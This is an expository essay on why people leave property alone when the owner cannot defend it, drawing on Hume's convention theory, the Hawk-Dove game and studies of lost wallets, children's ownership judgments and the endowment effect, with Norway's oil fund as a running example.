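# Respect for property through convention, legitimacy and ideology

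## What it means to respect property without being forced to

Respect for property means leaving alone what other people hold, even when one could take it. Economists, lawyers, biologists and philosophers have tried to explain why it is so common. Some trace it to the owner's strength, or to the profit a ruler draws from owners who feel safe. Others trace it to shared expectations about who has what, or to beliefs about who ought to have it. Which explanation is right matters a good deal when the owner is much weaker than the party who might take the property, but hardly at all in everyday cases where the owner can call the police.

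Norway is an owner of this kind. It has 5.6 million people and a state investment fund, built from oil and gas income, that is worth more than $2 trillion according to Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026). *Positive return on the fund's investments* (2026), published by the fund's manager, NBIM, reports that 12,148.5 billion kroner, or 52.87 percent of the fund, was in the United States on 30 June 2026. That is about 2.2 million kroner for every Norwegian. The Norwegian government estimates that transfers from the fund will pay for about 27 percent of its 2026 budget. The United States has so far left the American holdings alone, although it could freeze or seize them and Norway could not get any of them back by force.

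Norwegians do not take this for granted. In a letter to the finance ministry, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), Norges Bank cited a government commission's view that the fund may be more likely than comparable private investors to have its assets frozen or confiscated. The bank added that the fund is too large to sell its holdings quickly in a crisis. In November 2026, *Slår alarm* (Vosgraff, 2026) reported the economist Steinar Juel's fear that the money could be locked in the United States if relations worsened.

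### The strategic answer

Respect for property can be strategic, meaning that people leave property alone because the owner's strength or future usefulness makes taking it unprofitable. The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known version of this explanation. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, but a bandit who settles down and expects to rule for years does better by taking a regular share and keeping other thieves away, because people plant more when they expect to keep part of the harvest. A ruler who expects to fall next month, or who needs cash for a war, has much less reason to hold back. A related account concerns bargains within an elite, which each side keeps because the other can enforce them. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the English Crown became a reliable borrower after 1688 because Parliament, where men of property sat, could now punish a king who broke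 his word.

This fits Norway well enough. American firms and the Treasury will want foreign money next year too, and a seizure would frighten other lenders. But an official in Washington who thought the seizure simply wrong, or who had never considered it because the law treats the shares as Norway's, would have behaved the same way. When several motives would all lead to the same good conduct, that conduct is weak evidence for any one of them.

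### Four other reasons to leave a field alone

Some of the confusion comes from the word "property". Possession is physical control of a thing, whether or not others accept it as rightful. Property is a claim to a thing, where others generally recognise the claim and leave the thing alone. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the ‘economics of property rights’ devalues property and legal rights*, complains that his colleagues have merged the two. Yoram Barzel, for instance, defined property by what people believe they can do with an asset. Hodgson points out that, on this definition, a thief who keeps what he stole acquires a substantial property right in it. Hodgson reserves the word for claims that state law recognises and courts enforce. That seems too narrow, since people without a state also leave each other's things alone, but the wider definition still supports his main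 point that property, unlike possession, requires a relation between people.

Imagine an old man who lives alone and has an unguarded field of ripe barley. A neighbour comes past with a cart and three grown sons. The neighbour is the taker, the party that could seize what another holds and must decide whether to. He drives on without taking any barley. This cannot be strategic respect, because the old man can neither fight him nor do anything for him later.

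A villager who leaves his neighbour's crop alone may be following a convention, which is a regularity each person follows because he expects the others to, though a different one could have served as well. In this village the crop belongs to whoever sowed it, but it could have belonged to whichever family drew the field by lot that year. The villager has sown a field too, and he expects his neighbour to leave his crop alone in return. In *Justice and Property*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote that it is in each person's interest to leave others their goods provided they leave him his, and that nobody needs to promise anything. If the whole village switched to drawing lots, a man with only this motive would switch too, without regret.

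He may also be following a norm, a rule people follow partly because they think they ought to and expect disapproval if they do not. In that case he would leave the barley standing even if he had no field of his own to protect.

Legitimacy is the belief that a holding, a rule or an authority is rightful and so deserves compliance. Suppose a neighbour once claimed a farmer's field in court and lost. He still thinks the judge was wrong, but he stays out because he accepts that the judge had the right to decide. If he saw proof that the judge took a bribe, he might come back with a cart to take the crop, even though he has not changed his mind about theft in general.

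Ideology is a broader, connected set of beliefs that explains and justifies who owns what, including why there are private fields at all and why one family has forty of them and another has none. Some villagers might believe that labour earns land, others that God gave it to the lords. Such beliefs matter most for the landless, because a labourer with nothing to protect gains little from a convention of leaving each other's property alone. If he still doesn't take the barley, somebody has probably given him a reason to think the arrangement is just. Real villagers have several of these motives at once and may not know which one leads them to respect property.

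### How a rule can hold without a guard

A convention stays in place when it is what game theorists call an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing their own conduct while everyone else carries on as before. Driving on the right and driving on the left are both equilibria. A rule that the sower keeps the crop can be an equilibrium, and so can a miserable arrangement in which every family sleeps in its field with a club, since the first family to go home would lose its harvest.

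When several equilibria are possible, people need a way to settle on the same one. Often they use a focal point, a solution they can each choose without talking because it stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if nothing had been arranged, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon, though the station was no better a meeting place than many others. Sowing can be a focal point in the village because everyone can see who did it.

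Ownership also has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows whose field it is, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. If a neighbour knows whose field it is but believes the other villagers do not, he can expect to load his cart unchallenged, because nobody would recognise the theft. A boundary stone beside the road makes ownership common knowledge in the village, and land registers do the same on a larger scale.

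Conventions also stop binding a person when nobody around him follows them. In *Of Justice*, Hume imagines a virtuous man who falls among ruffians and arms himself with any sword in reach, whoever owns it. Hume does not blame him, because respecting property when nobody else does would protect neither him nor anyone else.

### In what sense these reasons are "non-strategic"

Respect for property through convention is only partly non-strategic. Once the neighbour expects the others to follow the rule, following it is in his own interest. The non-strategic part is the content of the rule, which gives the barley to the sower even if he is the weakest man in the village. A rule that gave it to someone else might have been just as stable. (Biologists reach a similar result for animals with a model called the Hawk-Dove game.) So a convention can protect the weak even if nobody is generous, as long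 as the strong need the convention too.

Norms and legitimacy require more of people, because following them means forgoing a gain. Many economists would reply that nobody forgoes anything, because the honest neighbour values the satisfaction of being honest more than the barley. Hodgson answers that this makes moral language meaningless, since the point of acting morally is that it need not serve one's interest, and that a theory that can count any motive as utility rules nothing out. He seems right that the economists' reply explains little. One can still ask, without settling this dispute, whether people give up material gains for such reasons and how large those gains are.

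Hodgson relies mainly on surveys. Tom Tyler questioned several hundred people in Chicago and found that how likely and how severe they thought punishment would be had relatively little to do with whether they obeyed the law. Their sense of obligation mattered more, including the belief that the authorities had a right to make rules. In another American sample, 70 percent agreed that a law "must always be obeyed", but people can easily say this to an interviewer and may not act on it. The respondents are also far weaker than the state they obey, so their answers are a poor guide to how a state or a ruling group treats people weaker than itself.

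Hodgson also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which most adults gave a stranger what they believed were painful or even deadly electric shocks because a man posing as a scientist told them to. Hodgson thinks this shows how deeply people respect authority. That respect should worry property owners as much as it reassures them, because it will also help an authority that wants to seize their property find people to do it.

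### If the owner could not resist, what would still stop the taker?

In the same essay Hume imagines rational creatures living among humans and so weak that they could never resist, or make anyone feel their resentment. He thinks we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice, and that they could hold no property against us. Their only protection would be "our compassion and kindness", and his own examples suggest that this protection is weak. Europeans, he says, imagined they were in this position towards the Indians, and abandoned the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice.

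Hume then adds a less clear-cut case. Men, when united, have everywhere had the force to keep women without property, yet women are commonly able "to break the confederacy" through their ties to individual men. Hume attributes this to charm, but it also shows a more general limit of his example. His helpless creatures face masters who all stand together, and real takers are seldom so united. Even when the victim can do nothing, other people may react. The outside cost of taking is what the taker loses through the reactions of people other than the victim. If Washington seized Norway's shares, the outside cost would include foreign investors pulling out and perhaps American judges and voters turning against the government. The inner cost of taking is what the taker loses because he thinks the taking is wrong.

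The pieces fit into a simple inequality. Let G be the gain from taking, R the cost that comes from the owner, either through resistance or through the loss of his future usefulness, O the outside cost and I the inner cost. The taker holds back when

R + O + I > G.

Strategic accounts mainly emphasize R and the part of O that comes from allies who can enforce a bargain. Hume's creatures have an R of zero. Convention and legitimacy can then raise I for a taker who accepts them, and O even for one who does not, because bystanders react to a theft only if they see it as theft and expect others to do the same. Even a quite cynical government may therefore leave property alone because it expects other people to object if it takes it.

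A story in Plato's *Republic* takes away O as well. A man finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon, who tells the story, claims that nobody with such a ring would resist taking other people's goods. In the terms above, he claims that I is close to zero for everyone.

Researchers can test whether people respect property without being forced to, at least for small sums. In a field experiment published in 2019 as *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, museums and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. The assistants told an employee at the counter that they had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to deal with it, and left no contact details. Each wallet was a transparent case holding a key, a grocery list and business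 cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. Employees contacted the owner for 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried $94.15. Employees there reported 46 percent of the wallets with no money, 61 percent of those with the small sum and 72 percent of those with the large one. Top academic economists asked to predict the American results had expected the reporting rate to fall slightly.

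Fear of getting caught does not explain the pattern, since cameras, onlookers and differences between American states' lost-property laws made no meaningful difference to it. It seems to come instead from concern for the owner and from what the researchers call theft aversion. Leaving the key out of a wallet with money lowered the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points, which looks like concern for the owner because the key is useful only to him. In separate surveys, people also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, while the key made no reliable difference to that feeling. Only compassion protected Hume's helpless creatures, but theft aversion is a further restraint, which depends on what the taker thinks of himself. In this range of sums, I even seems to rise with G, and sometimes faster.

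It is unclear how far this result generalizes. Average reporting rates ranged from 14 percent to 76 percent across countries, and people may behave differently when much more than ninety-four dollars is at stake. The employees had also grown up among owners who can usually defend what they have, and they may have applied a habit learned there to a stranger who could not. The result does not show whether the habit would form, or last, towards people who could never resist.

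### Why the question has become pressing

Plans for sharing the wealth from artificial intelligence depend on whether people will respect property without being forced to. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that once machines can do all the work, the share of income going to owners of capital, historically 20 to 40 percent in rich countries, will rise towards 100 percent. Wages would then support almost nobody, and in 2022 some 42 percent of Americans owned no stock. He proposes steep taxes on capital and large inheritances, subsidies for small inheritances, and a redistribution of capital itself, so that ordinary people own some of the machines.

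A citizen living on such a holding would be roughly in Norway's position, with a paper claim on assets that somebody else controls. He would have less bargaining power than Norway, because the economy would no longer need his work and, by Trammell's account, might not need much of his savings either. Trammell notes that a ruling group with a robotic army could put down a revolt without popular support, though he thinks democracy can survive if enough people keep some real power. The shares and inheritances are worth something only if those who control the machines, or conceivably the machines themselves, keep honouring claims that the holders cannot defend.

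## Property as a convention

In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that people need a convention about property because the things they acquire through work and luck can be carried off undamaged, and there are never enough of them to satisfy everyone. By contrast, nobody can take away a man's peace of mind, and others gain nothing by injuring his body. Hume did not expect kindness to solve the problem. He thought most heads of families spend more on their wives and children than on themselves, but a man who loves his children can have as much reason to rob a stranger as a selfish man has.

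Hume thought that only greed is strong enough to restrain greed, and that it does so once people notice they benefit from mutual restraint. Two men rowing a boat pull together because each man's stroke is useful only if the other pulls too. Respect for possessions develops in a similar way, though slowly, as people repeatedly experience the trouble caused by breaking the rule. Hume compared this with the growth of languages and the use of gold as money. He doubted that people had ever lived for long without such a rule, because every parent has to impose one to keep peace among the children.

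On this account, the idea of property comes after the convention. Before people had the habit of leaving each other's possessions alone, "mine" could only have meant "in my hands". Hume insisted on this order because a sense of property is possible only once the habit exists, so using that sense to explain the habit would be circular.

Hume is less clear about how much people have to understand. In *The Evolution of Property Rights* (2008), the legal scholar James Krier distinguishes cooperation, where people work together for a shared purpose, from convergence, where they reach the same result without planning it. Hume's rowers cooperate, but his comparison with language suggests convergence. Later writers have mostly developed convergence, because it allows a rule to arise among people who never thought about its advantages.

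### Why the holder and not somebody else

People can agree that possessions should be stable and still quarrel about who gets which field. In the next part of the *Treatise*, Hume argued that they cannot settle this by asking who would make the best use of it, since every claimant will name himself. He thought they settle it through imagination. They already associate a man with what he holds, so they find it natural to let him keep it. They also associate a calf with the cow's owner, and a dead man's goods with his children.

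Hume knew that imagination sometimes doesn't settle who owns something. In his example, two Greek colonies each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The messengers raced for it, and the slower one, seeing that he would lose, threw his spear into the gate before his rival arrived. Hume thought nobody could decide which colony owned the city.

Schelling's focal points are a modern version of the same idea, and they work even when people's interests conflict. Schelling paired strangers who could not talk to each other and asked each to name heads or tails. If both named heads, player A would get three dollars and player B two. If both named tails, the amounts would be reversed, and if their answers differed, neither would get anything. Most of the B players named heads too. They accepted the smaller share because heads was the more obvious answer, and holding out for tails would probably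 have left them with nothing. A man who lets the current holder keep a field may be reasoning in the same way.

The philosopher David Lewis turned Hume's account into a general definition in *Convention* (1969). The definition keeps the mutual expectations and the possibility of an alternative rule, and makes common knowledge a requirement. Lewis also required that each person want the others to keep following the rule. This condition holds for driving on the right but is a problem for property.

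### The Hawk-Dove game

Biologists devised the Hawk-Dove game to study how animals fight over food and territory. Two individuals want something worth V = 10 to each of them. Each can play Hawk, which means fighting for it, or Dove, which means giving way if the other fights. A Hawk who meets a Dove gets 10 and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves share and get 5 each. Two Hawks fight, each wins half the time, and the loser suffers an injury that costs C = 20, so each expects

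½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5.

If nothing distinguishes the two players, the population settles into a state where a given player fights in half of their encounters. Everyone then averages 2.5, although sharing peacefully would give them 5.

They can do better if one of them already holds the thing and both can see who does. The possessor rule, which biologists call the bourgeois strategy, is to fight for what you hold and give way to other holders. Suppose everyone follows this rule and each person is the holder half the time. The table shows what one person among them would get from each way of behaving.

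| Conduct | When he holds the thing | When the other holds it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the possessor rule | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always fights | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Always gives way | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Gives up what he holds, fights for what others hold | 5 | −5 | 0 |

The rule is stable because nobody gains by breaking it. The holder is no stronger than the other person and does not want the thing more. Possession matters only because both people use it to predict who will fight.

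The same arithmetic supports the opposite rule, "give up what you hold, fight for what others hold". If everyone follows it, newcomers get 10, holders get nothing, and each person again averages 5. Anyone who defends his own things gets hurt. The game explains why some rule is likely to emerge between equals, but not why it should favour the holder.

The economist Robert Sugden extended this reasoning from animals to people by replacing natural selection with learning. People try things, repeat what works, and gradually come to follow a rule that nobody chose. Sugden also needed a looser definition of convention than Lewis's. A man who gives way to a holder gets nothing, but he would get 5 if the holder gave way too, so he would prefer that holders abandon the rule. For Sugden, a convention is any stable equilibrium in a game that has more than one, whether or not people are glad that others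 follow it. This seems right for property, since the landless may well resent landowners for defending their fields, while drivers rarely resent other drivers for keeping to the right.

### When the taker is stronger

The possessor rule is stable in this game because the two sides are evenly matched. Suppose instead that the taker wins a fight with probability p. If he attacks a holder who resists, he expects

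pV − (1 − p)C = 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20.

A taker attacks if his expected net gain from fighting, pV − (1 − p)C, exceeds the outside cost O and the inner cost I of taking combined. In the inequality R + O + I > G, the gain G is now pV, and R, the cost that comes from the owner, is (1 − p)C. If O and I are both zero, the possessor rule fails once p is above 2/3. A taker who wins nine fights in ten expects a net gain of 7, so O and I together must exceed 7 to stop him. If he always wins, he gains the full 10, so O and I together must exceed 10.

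The possessor rule can protect even a moderately weak holder, such as one who would lose six fights in ten. A holder who resists an attack expects 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, which is below zero once p is above 1/3. When p lies between 1/3 and 2/3, each side would rather give way than fight, so whichever rule people expect is stable. But the holder is safe only while the taker believes he will resist. If the taker expects him to surrender, taking is worth 10 without a fight, and only O and I can prevent it.

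More valuable things are harder to protect. With O and I at zero, the general threshold is p = C/(V + C). If V rises to 40 while C stays at 20, the threshold drops to 1/3 and even an equally strong challenger will attack.

This extension is only an illustration, since V, C and p are invented numbers and real disputes seldom consist of a single fight. Still, it shows when convention alone is not enough to protect possessions. Hume's helpless creatures are the case p = 1, where respect for their possessions depends entirely on O and I. Other people who follow the possessor rule might turn against a taker who breaks it, because he may rob them next, or they might decide that he is no danger to them. "Respect the possessions of anyone who can fight" could also be a stable convention, and it would suit the strong very well. The main obstacle would be deciding who counts as able to fight, since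 a man slightly weaker than his neighbours would worry about being the next exception.

A related weakness appears among equally strong people. In the table, everyone holds something half the time, but in most societies some people hold very little year after year. The biologist Alan Grafen called the result the desperado effect. An animal that will never get a territory by giving way has little to lose from an injury, so it may as well fight.

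### Do people follow the possessor rule in practice?

Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, had 474 people, most of them university students in Italy, play the Hawk-Dove game for money. They played 30 rounds in groups of six, each time against a random member of their group. The prize was 50 tokens, worth one euro, and injury cost 100. Two Doves got 15 each, because the experimenters attached a cost to sharing. The instructions called the moves A and B and never used the words "property" or "possession".

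The experimenters varied how they distinguished the two players before each round. In one version, the computer gave the 50 tokens to one of them at random. In another, each player spent a minute moving sliders on a screen, and whoever placed more of them correctly got the tokens. In a third, the tokens went to whoever first found a code hidden behind one of 25 squares. In two further versions, nobody held the tokens before the contest. Instead, one player was red and the other blue, with the colours assigned either at random or by who won the same race for the code.

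Random colours did not work as well as possession, which suggests that not just any visible difference is enough for players to coordinate. Only one of the 15 groups with random colours settled into a clear pattern. Fabbri and colleagues report that possession led players to the possessor rule and never to its opposite. Pairs coordinated on this rule most often when the holder had worked for the tokens and somewhat less often when the tokens were a gift, though that difference was only marginally significant.

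Possession itself is a less certain explanation for this. A colour won in the race produced about as much coordination as tokens won in the race, and more than tokens given as a gift. Players may have responded as much to who had earned the prize as to who had it.

Earning the tokens also changed the holders' behaviour more than the takers'. Holders who had worked for their tokens were the most willing to fight for them, although this willingness does little for a holder who would lose anyway. After the researchers controlled for personal characteristics, takers attacked about equally often whether the holder had earned his tokens or received them by luck.

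The players were equals, so the experiment tests which rule people choose, not whether the strong would obey it. The players had also grown up under property law. Fabbri and colleagues concede this but reply that young children also respect possession in psychological experiments.

*Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* describes another experiment, a laboratory economy in which people could specialise, trade, and take each other's goods at no cost and without resistance from the owner. Property still emerged in some groups, when members organised themselves, saw what they could gain from trade, and persuaded each other that everyone would benefit if nobody stole. When the experimenters offered ways for people to protect their goods, results got worse on average. Respect for property can therefore arise even where theft costs nothing, but these people all had something to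 sell each other, and a taker who needs nothing from the owner would not have the same reason to refrain.

### Why the opposite rule is so rare

Among animals, the possessor rule is far more common than its opposite. Fabbri and colleagues cite a survey of 100 papers on animal contests, which found the possessor rule in 84 species and the opposite rule in one. Biologists have offered several explanations. Under the opposite rule, nobody could keep anything long enough to use it, and a farmer who had to hand his field to the first passer-by would not bother to sow. The holder also often has more to lose. A bird that has learned where to feed in its territory would have to learn this again elsewhere. Finally, a field has one holder but may attract several takers, and the opposite rule would not settle which of them gets it.

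*Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018) cast doubt on whether those explanations were sufficient. In its simulations, every player visited another in each round and played Hawk-Dove. Players tended to repeat actions that had earned them higher payoffs, and learned separately how to behave as hosts and as visitors. When they visited each other at random, with the same payoffs at home and away, each of the two rules emerged in about half of the runs. When they also learned whom to visit, the opposite rule, in which visitors fight and hosts yield, became by far the most common result in populations of 20 to 2,000. It often prevailed even when the payoffs somewhat favoured hosts who fought.

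The process starts when one host happens to give way a little more than the rest. Visitors do well at his place, so more of them come, and they learn to play Hawk there. Because he meets so many Hawks, the host learns to give way at home almost every time. He also has to visit others, and when he finds another host who gives way, he learns to play Hawk away from home. He now follows the opposite rule, and the rest of the population soon learns it. Hosts do something similar when they offer a visitor the last piece of cake.

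But a host in this model who gives way keeps his home, or loses little in finding another. Foley and colleagues point out that severe scarcity could change the result. They conclude that territorial behaviour is probably widespread because territory is valuable in itself, not mainly because defending it is a convenient way to avoid fights.

Two of the team, Rory Smead and Patrick Forber, described a dilemma in *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022). Ownership can be a genuine convention when stakes are low, but it rarely evolves under those conditions. It does evolve when stakes are high, but then it is no longer conventional. Suppose, in the example above, that the thing is worth 30 to its holder and still 10 to the taker, and the two are equally strong. The holder would now gain ½ × 30 − ½ × 20 = 5 on average from a fight, so he will fight whatever anybody expects. The taker would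 still lose 5 on average, so he gives way, and only the possessor rule is stable.

Smead and Forber's solution is that a conventional rule need not have begun as a convention. If the value to the holder later falls back to 10, the opposite rule becomes possible, but nobody gains by being the first to adopt it. The possessor rule then survives because everyone expects others to follow it, although it began for a different reason.

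This seems plausible, and it somewhat weakens Hume's account. Convention would then better explain why respect for holders lasts than how it began. It would have begun because some holders were able and willing to fight, and weaker people would benefit only if the resulting habit extended to them.

### Is it property yet?

Hodgson would object that all of this is about possession. He accepts that evolution may have given people possessive instincts, but denies that these amount to property. Following the economist John Commons, he argues that even a simple sale involves three parties: the buyer, the seller, and an authority that recognises the transfer. He thinks courts and legislatures became necessary because customs conflicted and people broke them. A village can rely on shared habits, but a large society has too many rules for that, so its members must be disposed to obey legitimate authority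 as such. Hodgson is cautious about laboratory experiments in which property emerges unaided, because they rely on reputation and trust within small groups.

Hodgson argues that the dispute over calling possession an "economic property right" is about more than words, because changing the labels would leave the theory just as incomplete. It would still leave out people's moral reasons for obeying the law, and it would not explain how an owner can use a legal title as security for a loan, which someone who merely controls a house cannot do.

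The better reply is that law has to start from something. Smith (2014), in *The Elements of Possession*, treats possession as a "first cut". Conventions based on what stands out to people roughly assign things to persons, and property law refines the result. Hodgson himself grants that customs often become law and laws often become customs. Law also depends on expectations among the people who enforce it. A court can award a field to the old man, but the bailiff will carry out the order only if he expects his superiors and colleagues to support it.

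That reply saves Hume's general account, but the possessor rule is still not enough for modern property. Norway's American shares, unlike the old man's field, are entries in financial records, many of which American institutions keep. The United States therefore comes closer to physically controlling the shares than Norway does, and a rule that simply favoured the holder would not protect Norway. A much more elaborate convention protects the fund, under which the people who keep the records treat the shares as belonging to someone in Oslo.

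## Intuitions about who owns what

Hume's account of property relies on people already associating a person with the things he holds. If they form such associations before anyone teaches them the local rules, a property convention can build on them. The convention might then also partly restrain a taker who no longer needs it. Psychologists have looked for these early intuitions mainly in children between two and five.

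### First holders

In *Determining who owns what* (Friedman and Neary, 2008), three- and four-year-olds heard stories in which one character played with a toy and then another did. When the experimenters asked whose toy it was, children of both ages favoured the character who had it first. The possessor rule would instead favour whoever has the toy now. A child with this intuition sides with an owner who has lost control of his property.

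Children sometimes respect prior possession. *Children's understanding of ownership transfers* (Blake and Harris, 2009) reviews observations of toddlers fighting over toys. At 18 months, children who had taken a toy resisted equally whether its previous holder or another child tried to take it. At 44 months, they resisted the previous holder less.

Two later experiments suggest that children do more than apply a rule that the first holder is the owner. Friedman, van de Vondervoort and colleagues argue in *First possession, history, and young children's ownership judgments* that children reason about the object's past. A boy who has a ball at the start of a story presumably got it from somewhere, so it is probably his. Property law similarly gives an earlier possessor a better right than a later one, as Friedman and Neary point out in *First Possession Beyond the Law*.

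### Gifts and thefts

Blake and Harris tested whether children always side with an object's first holder, which would mean never accepting that a gift changes owners for good. The 179 children were nearly all visitors to a Boston museum. An experimenter acted out two stories with dolls. In one, Jill wraps a toy horse from her bedroom and gives it to Sarah at Sarah's birthday party. In the other, Billy brings his toy bus to the park, and John takes it while Billy is getting a drink of water. After each story, the children said whose toy it was now, who could take it home, and whether the new holder had to give it back. A second experiment, with 96 children, used adult dolls and objects such as a lamp and a stool.

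The table shows the percentage of children who got at least five of the six answers right, and the percentage who sided with the first holder at least five times out of six.

| Age | Right, child dolls | Right, adult dolls | First holder, child dolls | First holder, adult dolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 31 | 50 | 44 |
| 3 | 37 | 29 | 29 | 39 |
| 4 | 42 | 26 | 15 | 19 |
| 5 | 73 | 64 | 8 | 8 |

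Even the two-year-olds did better than chance on the theft story. Many got the gift story wrong because they thought the horse was still Jill's. Most five-year-olds got both stories right.

When the dolls were adults, a third of the four-year-olds sided with whoever ended up with the object, even if that was the thief. Blake and Harris suggest that this is because children of this age have often had things taken away by their parents and have rarely seen an adult punished for stealing. They warn that the two sets of stories also differed in other ways. If their explanation is right, some children infer that adults have a right to keep whatever they have the power to take.

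It is unclear whether anyone taught the children to favour first holders. Mothers tell children as young as 13 months to leave other people's things alone. But in one study of families with a two-year-old and a four-year-old, parents backed the first holder and the current holder about equally often, so the children were probably not copying their parents. Blake and Harris think children who get mixed messages may treat "it stays with whoever had it first" as a safe guess. They are cautious about explaining the preference as an inherited instinct. Butterflies and horses show something like respect for first possession, but among primates, which are much closer to humans, the dominant animal usually gets the thing.

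### Work as a claim

Children also think that work can make something yours. Kanngiesser, Gjersoe and Hood (2010), in *The Effect of Creative Labor on Property-Ownership Transfer*, had an experimenter and a participant borrow modelling-clay objects from each other and mould them into new ones. Both preschoolers and adults were more likely to say the clay now belonged to the borrower if he had reshaped it than if he had only held it. Association for Psychological Science's *An intuitive sense of property* reports that turning a clay duck into a different duck was enough to create a claim, and that preschoolers accepted such claims much more often than adults did.

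The intuition that people own what they make seems less stable outside Western countries. In *The effect of labour on ownership decisions in two cultures* (2014), when participants had made objects themselves, Japanese preschoolers assigned the objects to their creators but Japanese adults did not. The pattern reversed when participants watched videos of other people's disputes.

This intuition supports the sower's claim to his barley, but it also gives a taker a reason to keep what he has improved. In the clay experiment, the maker had only borrowed the material. The value of the material limits this somewhat. In *Not by labor alone*, people were more willing to give a work of art to the artist rather than to the owner of the materials when the materials were cheap.

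Adults may also disagree about ownership without knowing it. In *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases*, 120 Americans judged whether simple events had transferred ownership of an object. They agreed on some events and were sharply divided on others, apparently because some cared most about what people intended and others about who physically had the object. Another 120 overestimated how much people would agree. This is a problem for a convention, because two people who each believe that everyone shares their view may each think the other is a thief.

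### The mug experiments

People also tend to value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to a random half of 59 Canadian students. For each price from zero to $9.50, the owners marked whether they would sell and the others whether they would buy. The experimenters then drew the actual price at random, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. The median owner wanted at least $5.75, while the median buyer would pay at most $2.25. If owning a mug made no difference to its value, about 14 or 15 mugs should have changed hands, but only six did.

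Franciosi et al. (1996) objected that the buyers had to spend their own money, whereas the sellers had got their mugs free and so were slightly richer. Another of the original experiments largely rules out this explanation. It included a third group, the choosers, who had no mug and at each price picked either a mug or the cash. Choosers and sellers face the same choice, since both end up with either a mug or money. But the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87. Most of the gap therefore came from reluctance to give the mug up. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains, which is also used to argue for time limits on old property claims.

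Such an effect would help to explain why holders defend what they have. Suppose two equally strong people play the Hawk-Dove game over the mug, and losing a fight costs $5. The owner expects

½ × 7.12 − ½ × 5 = 1.06

from fighting, while a challenger who values the mug as a chooser does expects

½ × 3.12 − ½ × 5 = −0.94.

The owner will fight to keep the mug and the challenger will not fight to take it, whatever convention they grew up with. But the owner's attachment to the mug gives a stronger person no reason to think that taking it is wrong.

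The effect is also less universal than the first results suggested. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler suspected that participants had misunderstood the procedure. They added training, paid practice rounds and anonymity, and found no significant gap for mugs. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had tried to rule out confusion by first having their students trade tokens redeemable for cash, which the students did almost exactly as theory predicted. This only partly rules out confusion, because each token's value was printed on the form, while the students had to decide for themselves what a mug was worth to them.

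John List gave people at sports memorabilia markets one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Ordinary collectors mostly kept what they had, but experienced dealers swapped about as often as they would if ownership made no difference. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had expected ownership to have no effect for goods that people hold only to resell, and a dealer may see most things that way.

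Coren Apicella and her colleagues offered similar swaps to the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. People who lived closer to markets showed an endowment effect, but people in remote camps did not. If the effect came from a universal ownership instinct, people in the remote camps should have shown it too. Perhaps people learn to treat things as individually theirs after some contact with trade, and dealers learn through long practice to treat them as stock. That would reconcile the two studies, but neither tested it.

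### Did evolution produce these intuitions?

In *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer (2022) argues that ownership intuitions evolved and come from two mental systems working together. One deals with competition for resources and resembles what other species use when they contest territory. The other deals with cooperation that benefits both sides, such as sharing and trade. Both respond to cues in the situation, and together they produce the feeling that "this is hers". Boyer thinks this explains more than a learned set of rules would. For example, people feel they have some claim to a seat on a bus or a place in a queue, though nobody thinks they own it in the full sense.

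The competitive system cannot be the whole explanation. A woman might fight to keep some of the things on her land and gladly give others away, but people would normally regard all of them as hers. *On intuitive versus institutional accounts of ownership* (Feeney and Hickey, 2023) contrasts Boyer's intuitions with formal legal accounts that base ownership on institutions, much as Hodgson does.

In Boyer's model, respect for someone's property comes from the cooperative system. People extend it by default to everyone in their cooperative community, though it can vary with how strongly the owner belongs. An outsider the taker has no reason to cooperate with may get much less respect, and the competitive system will not help him if he cannot fight. Hume's helpless creatures would be in this position.

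### Is theft only conventionally wrong?

Psychologists separate moral from conventional rules by asking whether an authority could change them. Most children think that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. In earlier studies, people treated stealing as a moral wrong, like hitting. This seems to count against Hume's view that rules about property are conventional.

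The philosophers Shaun Nichols and John Thrasher noticed a flaw in those studies. Saying that someone stole something already implies that it belonged to somebody else. As UC Irvine's *Ownership and Convention* (2022) explains, a question about stealing therefore cannot show whether people think the rules that made that person the owner are conventional. Nichols and Thrasher asked adults about people taking things like fish and strawberries, sometimes without mentioning stealing or a prior owner. In those cases, participants tended to say that an authority could make the taking acceptable. They also accepted that other cultures could have different rules.

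Participants accepted only some property rules. They thought nobody could take another person's hair or skin cells, even if a teacher said it was all right. They rejected some foreign rules outright. When they considered a culture that allowed people to take food from whoever had caught it, they tended to approve if food was plentiful but not if it was scarce. They also thought it wrong to take things from someone under a new rule applied retrospectively.

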